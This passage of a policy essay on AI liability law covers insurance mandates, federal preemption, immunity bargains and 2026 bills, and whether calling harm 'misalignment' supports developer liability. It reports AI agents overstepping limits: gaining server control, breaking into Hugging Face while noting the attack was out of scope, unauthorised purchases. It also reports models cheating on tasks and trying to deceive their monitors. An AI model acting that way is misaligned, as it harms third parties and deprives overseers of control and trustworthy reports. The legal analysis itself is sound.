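The proposals leave out an inexpensive measure suggested by AI Frontiers, a newsletter, which is to adapt part of the federal terrorism insurance programme for AI. Under that programme, the government collects data from insurers every year in an exercise the newsletter describes as a mix of war-gaming and underwriting. Trout's cases suggest this could help, because insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well once they had thought of them, even with poor data, but were unprepared for the attacks of September 11 and the long Covid-19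 lockdowns. Before making cover compulsory, a legislature could also use the exercise to estimate how much cover insurers might sell.

### What a mandate becomes if nobody sells the cover

If a legislature requires insurance that developers can't buy from an outside insurer, the law amounts to a ban unless the government supplies the cover or lets developers self-insure. Developers could also comply by buying policies with so many exclusions that they don't cover the risk.

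An official could judge whether insurers would make developers safer by asking who would lose money in a $2 billion disaster, and whether that party can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it.

| Result | Who would bear the $2 billion loss | Evidence beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Working insurance | Outside investors, or mostly other developers in a mutual | Premiums differ between developers of similar size and fall when one adds precautions |
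| Ban | Nobody, if the developer never trains or releases the model | No insurer offers any developer a price, whatever precautions it takes |
| State scheme | Taxpayers | The government guarantees most of the cover |
| Self-insurance | The developer | The insurer belongs to the developer or can pass the loss back to it |
| Empty cover | The developer until its money runs out, then the victims | The policy excludes the likeliest catastrophes |

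The legislature could require insurers to explain each refusal and state what would change their decision, which would help show whether the insurance requirement was screening out unsafe developers or banning all of them. If a developer added the safeguard an insurer asked for and then got a policy, the refusal would have worked as regulation. If every insurer replied that it did not sell AI catastrophe cover at all, the law would be a ban, which lawmakers can defend openly if they intend it but should not pass by accident. A year without offers would not be enough to tell, because a mutual takes time to organise, and early nuclear operators could not find cover until the government intervened.

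Self-insurance is the hardest result to detect. A statute can forbid a developer to buy its policy from its own subsidiary, but an outside insurer could issue the policy and then have that subsidiary cover the loss. The official would have to trace every such contract to find out who would bear the loss. A mutual owned by developers is also partly self-insurance. If five developers shared losses equally, the one responsible for a $2 billion disaster would bear $400 million and the other four would bear $1.6 billion between them. Members would therefore have a strong reason to inspect each other, but no reason to object to a risk they all want to take.

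A state scheme would pay victims reliably, but might not make developers any safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which is funded mostly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, regardless of how carefully the company handles the oil. Trout expects funds like this to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

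The first serious near miss under a mandate would be a good way to judge all these arrangements. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, an insurer acting as a regulator would investigate, then raise the developer's premium or demand better isolation before the next test. If the developer renewed its policy on the same terms without answering any questions, the mandate would not be making the developer safer.

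## Getting the rules enacted and keeping them in force

A judge with a suitable case could apply strict liability to a frontier developer without a new statute, but only a legislature can make developers buy insurance. Congress can override any rule a state adopts, and any legislature can weaken liability by offering developers immunity in return for audits or disclosure. By autumn 2026, US lawmakers had drafted about ten bills that would change who pays for AI harm, but none appears to have become law.

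### What judges, states and Congress can each deliver

Tort law in the United States changes mainly through state courts deciding individual cases, as Haykel notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A state supreme court could rule that deploying a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, and strict liability would then apply in that state without legislation. It could also drop the malice requirement for punitive damages, though it could not lift the constitutional limits on their size. It could not set up a fund or require developers who are not parties to the case to buy insurance.

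Judges also have to wait for the right case. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the suit against Character Technologies as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. But the ruling in that suit came from a federal trial court applying Florida law, which Florida's own courts are free to read differently. Because the parties settled, no appeal court will review it.

Leaving the matter to the states also produces different results for the same accident. Suppose an AI agent loses $1 million of its user's money and a jury finds the user half to blame. By Haykel's count, the user would recover nothing in four states and Washington, D.C., where any fault bars a negligence claim. The user would also recover nothing in another ten states, which bar a claim once the plaintiff's share of the blame reaches 50 percent. In 35 states the user would recover $500,000. These rules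 affect bystanders less, since they are usually not at fault.

A state legislature can do much more than a court. It can impose strict liability on developers, require insurance before a model's release, let insurers pay punitive damages, and count the value of a lost life in wrongful-death cases. The main weakness of a state law is its limited reach. Suppose a disaster does $10 billion of harm spread evenly across the US population, and courts apply the law of each victim's home state. If only Rhode Island had strict liability, the developer would owe about $30 million under it, since the state has about 0.3 percent of the population. A California law would cover about $1.2 billion. An insurance mandate could have a wider effect, because a policy that covers the developer's whole operation protects people everywhere, but a developer could avoid a small state's mandate by not selling there.

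Congress can apply one rule to the whole country. Only Congress could realistically create a national pool like the one for nuclear operators or commit the Treasury to covering the largest losses.

| Part of the package | Judges | State legislature | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, if they find the activity abnormally dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risks | Only within constitutional limits | Only within those limits, or as a separate penalty | Only within those limits, or as a separate penalty |
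| Compulsory insurance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government cover for the largest losses | No | Only on a small scale | Yes |

### How federal law could remove state liability

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject. This is called preemption, and it can block lawsuits under state law as well as state statutes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst during surgery. Federal regulators had approved the device, and federal law barred states from adding their own safety "requirements". The Supreme Court held that tort duties count as requirements, so the patient lost.

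A federal AI law could have the same effect even if nobody intended it, so advocates of liability want a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws that survive. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would preserve any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That should protect ordinary negligence suits and the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. State statutes written specifically for AI developers, such as Rhode Island's bills or an insurance mandate, would get less protection because they are not generally applicable.

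Even a clear savings clause may not preserve liability suits. The federal car safety statute at issue in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) provided that complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. A Congress that wanted to keep liability would therefore do well to state that its AI safety rules are minimum standards and that developers who comply with them can still be liable.

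The draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would almost certainly cover a state law requiring insurance before training. It probably would not cover a negligence suit, since negligence law applies to everyone. A strict liability statute for AI developers is harder to classify. Its supporters would argue that it concerns injuries rather than development, while a developer would reply that its purpose is to change how companies build models.

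AI capabilities can also change a lot in three years. In the summer of 2023, no AI agent could have broken into Hugging Face. If a disaster happened during the ban, its victims might have to rely on their state's existing general tort law.

A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A developer might then argue, as Medtronic did, that government review of its product should protect it from lawsuits. The argument would be weaker than Medtronic's if the government had only declined to block the model. A savings clause preserving the right to sue could prevent the dispute.

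### Immunity in return for audits or disclosure

Legislatures can also remove liability deliberately, as part of a bargain with developers. Haykel describes two such proposals from 2025.

California's SB 813 would let the state attorney general license private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI developers. Developers could volunteer for audits of how well they controlled serious risks, including catastrophic ones. In return, they would receive an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the plaintiff proves their case, against California tort suits for personal injury or property damage. The certifying body could withdraw a certificate, and the attorney general could shut down a certifying body that used obsolete methods or had come under the industry's influence. The bill was still a proposal when Haykel wrote in August 2025.

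The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced, covers AI systems used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer that published detailed documentation, including how its system fails, would be immune from claims over the system's errors unless it had been reckless or fraudulent. The professional would be liable for the harm instead. A doctor can check a system's advice about one patient, but few doctors could pay for an error the system made in thousands of hospitals at once.

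The case for these bargains is that a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits can be open about its problems. That would help with Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. But Haykel is doubtful about both bills. The certifying bodies in SB 813 would need paying customers, so they might compete by being lenient. Audit methods could become outdated within months, and it is unclear how the attorney general's office would notice. The scheme is also voluntary, so the most reckless developers could stay out.

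Haykel's best evidence that the science is not ready is an incident from February 2025, when OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorized purchases and had judged the agent fit for limited release. If the company that built the agent could not tell that its safeguards would fail, an outside auditor's certificate would be weak grounds for taking away a victim's right to sue.

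The objection to full immunity is stronger for catastrophic harm, which Haykel sets aside. SB 813 would replace liability with the certifying body's rules, so a certified developer would gain nothing from taking precautions the rules did not require. Weil most wants to encourage precautions of this kind.

Haykel suggests that legislatures could offer narrower protection instead. They could limit it to certain uses, as the RISE Act does, cap the damages a certified developer owes, or protect the developer only from claims by people who have a contract with it. Suppose a developer that could pay for the harm has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. Nine-tenths of the harm would fall on strangers and the rest on customers. A safety measure that no auditor requires would cost $30 million and halve the risk.

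| Protection for a certified developer | Expected damages saved by the measure | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Yes |
| Cap of $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| Immunity from customers' claims only | $45 million | Yes |
| Full immunity | $0 | No |

Immunity from customers' claims barely weakens the incentive because the developer remains liable to strangers, whom Weil most wants to protect. But a developer might not value that immunity enough to submit to an audit, since its contracts can already limit much of what it owes customers.

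Haykel also suggests making developers' immunity depend on paying into a no-fault compensation fund, so that victims would receive money without having to prove carelessness or a defect. This would ensure that victims of modest harms were compensated. Whether it made developers safer would depend on how the fund set their contributions. A flat charge would not reward care, which is the fault Trout found in the oil spill fund.

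An Illinois bill introduced in 2026 is more troubling. It would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. OpenAI supported it. On that description, liability would give developers the least reason to prevent the worst accidents. A developer whose model killed 100 people would owe nothing, while one whose model killed 99 could owe almost $1 billion at $10 million a life.

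### The record up to the summer of 2026

Rhode Island came closest to considering Weil's version of strict liability. Its Senate Judiciary Committee heard S 358 on March 18, 2025, and recommended holding it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). The bill went no further that year. The 2026 version, H 8052, does not appear to have passed either.

The AI LEAD Act has gained support in Congress but has not become law. Peter Welch of Vermont joined Senators Durbin and Hawley in sponsoring it in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *S2937*. The sponsors presented it mainly as a way to protect children from chatbots. That may be the easiest way to build support for AI liability, because chatbots have already hurt identifiable children, while an AI catastrophe has no victims yet who could testify before a committee.

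Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, runs to nearly 300 pages and contains much of the same liability language. Developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it would also require the most advanced developers to take part in federal evaluations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. Two years after enactment, it would repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by March 20, when Barnes & Thornburg described it. The draft also covers copyright, political bias and data centres' electricity costs, which gives many groups a reason to oppose it.

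The Obernolte–Trahan draft, called the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but it contains no strict liability. Four other representatives, two from each party, supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. An AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Many observers doubted it could pass the House or even leave committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. On September 1, Trahan was still urging the Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up (Whitford 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

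The European Union made more progress, but only with its directive on defective products. The Commission withdrew the separate AI Liability Directive in 2025. That proposal would have helped victims prove fault and causation, but it would not have imposed strict liability.

### The autumn of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and a series of public warnings from inside the laboratories changed the debate in Washington. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for leading developers to slow down together. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety.

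Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee to be wary of any request for an exemption from liability. He said the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In a television interview on September 21, he said the laboratories had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield", and that the administration would refuse to grant one (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

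This account confuses an antitrust waiver with protection from liability. An antitrust waiver would protect developers from competition law when they discuss safety, but they would still be liable to anyone their models hurt. Friedman's plan for shared liability would allow for such a waiver. Wright reports that Amodei asked only for the waiver in his essay. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think even that was necessary. Bessent's accusation fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill much better, although that was a state bill from earlier in the year.

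Other officials were also hostile to the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said companies that demanded their preferred rules before slowing down would look like blackmailers.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and Sacks both argue existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The task force did not say what would happen to a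 company that refused, and its statement does not give victims a new right to sue.

On September 30, Senator Hawley chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. Researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts testified (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Hawley called for new regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also said that developers should face product liability standards (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

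Around the same time, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*), a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability. Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, but the bill's criminal penalties could deter beyond that point if prosecutors could charge individual executives.

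On October 7, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. These are the central features of Weil's approach to ordinary damages, and the draft's focus on misconduct by agents resembles that of the Rhode Island bills. On the same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan's draft would need support from Republicans, whose administration says existing law is enough.

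### Whether existing law can carry the weight

Legal experts who spoke to Eastland doubted that it could. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide the blame between the developer and a business that gave the agent its instructions. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Weil, now at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

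Weil's opinion is unsurprising, since he has argued for years that the law needs changing, but the gap he describes is real, and the Rhode Island bills were meant to fill it. Bessent's statement that creators are liable for what they build describes the CLAIM Act better than it describes the existing law, which he wants to keep.

The administration's position does help advocates of liability in one respect, because a Treasury secretary who has publicly refused to give developers a liability shield will find it harder to support a federal law that contains one. But preemption could still have a similar effect less visibly, by removing state laws without replacing them with federal liability.

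### Liability added to regulation and liability offered in its place

The administration presents liability as a reason not to regulate. Weil also trusts liability more than detailed rules, but wants to make developers pay for harm that they can now leave others to bear. The two positions would have different results for Hugging Face. If Congress left the law alone, the company would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and might lose even then because its loss was financial. A strict liability statute that covered testing and financial loss would remove both obstacles.

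Blackburn's draft would require developers to undergo federal evaluations, and they would still be liable for harm after passing them. SB 813 would instead let audits replace liability. Disclosure rules can strengthen liability if developers can still be sued. Haykel points out that published safety practices would give courts a standard of reasonable care and help victims find out what a developer knew.

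| Proposal | Strict liability | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 5224 and S 358 (2025) | Yes, for wrongful conduct by the model | Committee held S 358 for further study |
| Rhode Island H 8052 (2026) | Yes, for wrongful conduct by the system | Does not appear to have passed |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, for a defective condition | Introduced, with new cosponsors in 2026 |
| RISE Act | No, and grants immunity | Introduced in 2025 |
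| California SB 813 | No, and gives certified developers a defence | Proposal in August 2025 |
| Illinois bill backed by OpenAI | No, and exempts critical harms | Introduced in 2026 |
| Blackburn draft | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | No | Discussion draft |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | No, but imposes a duty of care | Under negotiation |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | No, requires reasonable limits on hacking | Announced around October 1, 2026 |
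| CLAIM Act | Yes | Discussion draft |
| EU AI Liability Directive | No | Withdrawn in 2025 |

None of these proposals is known to include compulsory insurance, which only lawmakers can create, or punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Lawmakers have instead concentrated on strict liability, which courts could adopt without them. Strict liability would still be worth enacting, because judges may take decades to adopt it or may never do so. But on its own it would leave developers unable to pay the full damages in the largest disasters.

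The order in which Congress acts also matters. Trahan has backed both a three-year limit on state laws and a federal strict liability rule. If Congress passed the two together, victims would lose some state protection but gain a federal claim. If it passed only the limit, which has Republican support, states could not fill the gap with their own AI development laws until the three years ended. Supporters of liability could guard against this by making the limit take effect only when a federal liability rule does.

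## Whether developer liability follows from treating harm as a model defect

OpenAI used the terms of alignment research when it responded to California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company takes misalignment seriously and listed its responses to "misaligned model activity", including stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

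Some critics object to describing harm as a model defect. They argue that blaming misalignment, meaning that the model pursued something nobody intended, makes the harm sound like an engineering fault for the company to repair and obscures the decision to build and run the model. Others accept the description but think it supports liability. The law makes manufacturers pay for faulty toasters, so they argue that it should make developers pay for faulty models too. If that inference worked, advocates of liability could argue directly from the defect to damages and leave out most of the economics.

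### The dispute over the word "misalignment"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the criticism most directly in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model's outputs result from processes and decisions made by people, and they prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards. They reconstruct 64 days of decisions from OpenAI's disclosures.

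| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | Made partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7 |
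| July 10–13 | About 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face | Confirmed its models' involvement on July 20 |
| July 23–29 | One copy of a model was still running on July 29 | Began shutting down the research models on July 23 |

If OpenAI had stopped the run on June 27, its models would have been just as misaligned, but Hugging Face would probably have been safe. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk helping the company defend itself, because that approach makes the incident look novel and hard to foresee.

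In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that harms are by-products of design choices and of decisions about how to deliver a model, and that portraying AI as dangerous and in need of control helps developers evade accountability. They examined 94 alignment papers and found that most never define human values. This is good evidence that the field uses its central idea loosely, but not that the idea has helped any company avoid paying for harm. They rely on earlier critics for that claim.

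In *‘Going rogue’* (2026), the journalist Kamal Ahmed collects similar complaints about that phrase. The neuroscientist Anil Seth says that in one case involving Anthropic, the agents did exactly what people had told them to do. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, speaks of "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

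Gravestein (2026), in *The Great Misalignment*, thinks the word "misalignment" shifts blame from the maker to the machine, but also that misalignment is "just another word for faulty design". In Gravestein's view, a broken product goes back to the factory, and if the factory can't repair it, perhaps the public should not be using it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, puts this view in legal terms, treating an agent that drifts from its task as a product with a design defect, for which the developer is strictly liable.

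Companies that have blamed their AI systems in court have done badly. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own promises, and lost. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, discusses both cases and warns that excusing companies for faulty AI would reward them for replacing employees with it. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, also stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

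Both court cases concerned false statements by a company's own system to the public, which are easier to attribute to the company than a break-in during a test. Still, the cases suggest that calling a system "misaligned" is unlikely to work as a legal defense. The critics have a stronger point about evidence, because an investigator who spends months asking why the agents sought the test answers may never ask who approved the restart on July 7 and what they knew.

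The word "misalignment" can also hurt the company that uses it, because a developer that publishes research on misalignment will struggle to call it unforeseeable. Yao discusses the view that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the particular one. California's complaint cites both the model's defects and the company's conduct. According to Boone, it alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. But the California Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decision to test models that it knew to be dangerous. The known flaws help make that decision look careless.

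### The argument from defect to liability

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The model was defective.
2. The developer caused the defect.
3. Whoever causes a defect should pay for the harm it does.

If all three are true, the developer should pay.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls a system misaligned when it behaves differently from what its developers or users intended. This definition covers both a model that lies in pursuit of some deeper goal and one that mistakenly tells a driver to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic.

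Harm alone can't show that a model was misaligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe intentions directly, so after an accident almost any bad result can pass for an unintended one. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its makers would have been delighted, but if transformers later did severe harm, this well-behaved system would count as misaligned decades afterwards under a test based on results. Großmann compares this with hindsight in negligence cases, where a court is supposed to judge what the defendant could have known at the time.

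A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of what the developer intended beforehand and of how the model behaved. The Hugging Face case has both. Großmann reports that METR, which investigated the break-in, called it a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but the task was impossible, its peers were attacking anyway and they should continue.

The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent was not really running amok. According to the magazine, the agent pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. On that reading, the model still did something OpenAI did not want, but the fault lay partly in the task it was given.

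The developer chooses the training data, tasks and rewards, so it has usually caused the defect if nobody else has modified the model. Gravestein says that OpenAI's training rewarded persistence above all, and cites an account of how the company accidentally gave its models impossible tasks.

A developer may cause a flaw without being able to avoid it. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the labs have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop models behaving like this and still can't. Großmann cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify an alignment property for every sufficiently powerful model on every input. These results describe the worst case, so an engineer might still be able to check a particular model for a particular fault.

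If no developer could have trained the flaw out, a victim who has to describe a feasible safer model will struggle to do so. The same fact helps a victim who relies on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, since that rule applies when reasonable care can't remove the danger. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control OpenAI's agents. They and Hobbhahn can both be right, because a company may not know how to train a model not to hack but still know how to switch it off. The victim could then point to the lack of a control instead of describing a safer model.

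A developer can train a defective model without owing anyone damages. When OpenAI's agents gained control of an internal server in early July, the models were faulty, OpenAI had trained them and the damage was real. But the server belonged to OpenAI, so up to that point it had harmed mainly itself, and nobody would say it owed damages for that. A developer also owes nothing to the driver who walked to the car wash on a model's advice.

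A supporter of the argument could reply that "defect" should have its legal meaning. The last premise is then close to true by definition, because a court calls a product defective only when it falls short of a standard that manufacturers are liable for failing to meet. But the opening premise becomes much harder to establish, because the plaintiff must show not only that the model did something nobody intended but also that its design, warnings or safeguards fell below that standard. The argument seems to work only because the meaning of "defective" changes between the premises.

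### Engineering defects and legal defects

A model has an engineering defect if it does something nobody intended, and a legal defect if its design or release fell short of a legal standard. Many accidents involve both, but a model can have one without the other.

Yao describes a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

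Nobody had intended the sponsorship. Yao thinks the developer may be liable if its product let an agent commit that much money without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the product had both safeguards and the user had switched them off after a clear and specific warning, the agent's behaviour, and therefore the engineering defect, would be the same. But Yao accepts that the user's informed choice could reduce the claim or support a defence against it.

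If a criminal asks an AI model for a computer worm and receives one that works, the model has done what its user wanted. If the developer never tried to make it refuse such requests, it has not departed from the developer's intentions either. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a court could still find the AI model defective, because the bill counts weak safeguards against foreseeable misuse as evidence of a defect.

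Better alignment may make this kind of case more common. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that generally intelligent AI aligned with its users' goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, although some approaches could in principle avoid this.

A law that held developers liable only for engineering defects would therefore give them an incentive to trade the risk of defects for the risk of misuse, even when the total risk stayed the same. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster by disobeying its users, and a 0.2 percent chance of helping a criminal cause one by obeying. The expected harm is $120 million. For $20 million, the developer can make the model more obedient, which swaps the two probabilities. The expected harm is still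 $120 million, but the developer's expected liability falls from $100 million to $20 million, a net gain of $60 million after the cost of the change.

Rhode Island's H 5224 comes closest to writing into law the idea that harm is a model defect. It makes developers liable for wrongful conduct that the user neither intended nor could have anticipated, but excuses a "capabilities failure", in which the model merely performs worse than the user expected. Although the text doesn't mention misalignment or defects, this looks like the distinction between a model that pursues the wrong thing and one that isn't good enough at the right thing.

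The same harm can result from a lack of capability or from misalignment. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up storage space, the agent deletes patients' allergy records, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong drug. The agent may have mistaken the records for duplicates, which would be a lack of capability, or it may have recognised them and deleted them anyway because that was the quickest way to meet its target, which would be misalignment. Engineers might have to study the model's internal workings to find out which happened, and they might fail.

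The jury would not need to know which explanation was correct. A clerk who deleted medical records without checking them would be negligent, so the agent's conduct meets the bill's test either way. The developer would be liable unless the hospital could have anticipated the deletion. A developer would not be liable under the bill for a misaligned agent that did nothing wrongful by human standards. This is a sensible choice for victims, who can't inspect a neural network. But even the bill closest to the idea of misalignment bases liability on whether the conduct was wrongful, regardless of its cause.

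### The premises that each remedy needs

Weil presents liability as a response to an externality, because developers create risks that other people bear. Weil calls the AI system in the clinical-trial example misaligned, meaning it was not doing what its deployers wanted. But the argument for making its developer pay would be the same if the system had harmed strangers while doing exactly what it was told.

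The rule for abnormally dangerous activities is the clearest example of liability without a defect. A contractor whose dynamite works perfectly must still pay if the rubble breaks a window. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should apply this rule to advanced AI, partly because judges and juries would then not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what counts as responsible design. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly liable for the harm, although a user usually has no part in causing a defect. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical injury and property damage, so they would have to extend it to cover stolen data, which matters for Hugging Face.

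The computer scientist Cal Newport compares a long-running AI agent to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to its back. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, nobody says that it has gone rogue. Dogs are unpredictable, so it was foolish to attach something dangerous to one. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport calls running hacking agents for days without monitoring them "spectacularly negligent". Somebody has to pay for the damage in his example, as with Gravestein's toaster, even though the dog, unlike the toaster, is not defective.

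Punitive damages and compulsory insurance each need a justification beyond treating harm as a model defect. For each remedy, the table lists one case where there is a defect but no reason for the remedy, and another where there is a reason for the remedy but no engineering defect.

| Remedy | Premise it needs | Defect, but no reason for the remedy | Reason for the remedy, but no defect |
|---|---|---|---|
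| Strict liability | The harm falls on outsiders | Agents damage only their developer's own server | An obedient model helps a criminal attack a stranger |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risks | The developer risked harm too large to compensate | A model misreads a prescription | An obedient model helps someone make a germ that sickens ten people and could have killed millions |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer could not pay for the harm | A developer worth $50 billion faces at most $10 million in claims | A developer worth $1 billion sells an obedient model that criminals could use to do $10 billion of damage |

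Shavell's formula for the right level of care also has no term that records whether a machine malfunctioned.

Harm to outsiders is not a sufficient reason for tort liability either. Großmann argues that AI systems can do damage in combination even when each does what its owner wants. Suppose hundreds of trading agents from a dozen companies react to the same news, all sell within a minute and wipe out a pension fund. No model has malfunctioned and the pensioners are outsiders, but they probably could not trace their loss to any one developer. Strict liability also requires a cause that the victim can identify, and Großmann expects harms without an identifiable cause to become a major part of the danger. Weil accepts a similar limit for harm that arises through competition between companies.

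### What the idea of a defect contributes

Treating harm as a model defect gives victims a claim under existing law. If a court finds that a model is a product, it can apply product liability law without deciding that frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting. For victims with hospital bills, this may matter more than whether the legal theory is elegant.

Treating harm as a model defect also helps to decide who should pay. Employers are liable for their employees' torts, but not when an employee abandons the job for a purpose of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao argues that a user likewise should not have to pay when an agent drops its assigned task for an aim that nobody gave it. An employee on a frolic can be sued personally, but an agent has no money, so Yao places strict liability on the developer for building an agent that could abandon its task without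 checking with anyone. The defect is a reason to hold the developer liable rather than the user, but a separate argument is needed for why the victim should not bear the loss.

Many supporters of product liability are not particularly interested in misalignment. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier said that the company had put children at great risk and let "a dangerous product" reach millions of people, Action News Jax reported. The claims include strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A court could find a chatbot's design defective because it keeps a lonely child talking for hours, even if its designers wanted it to do that.

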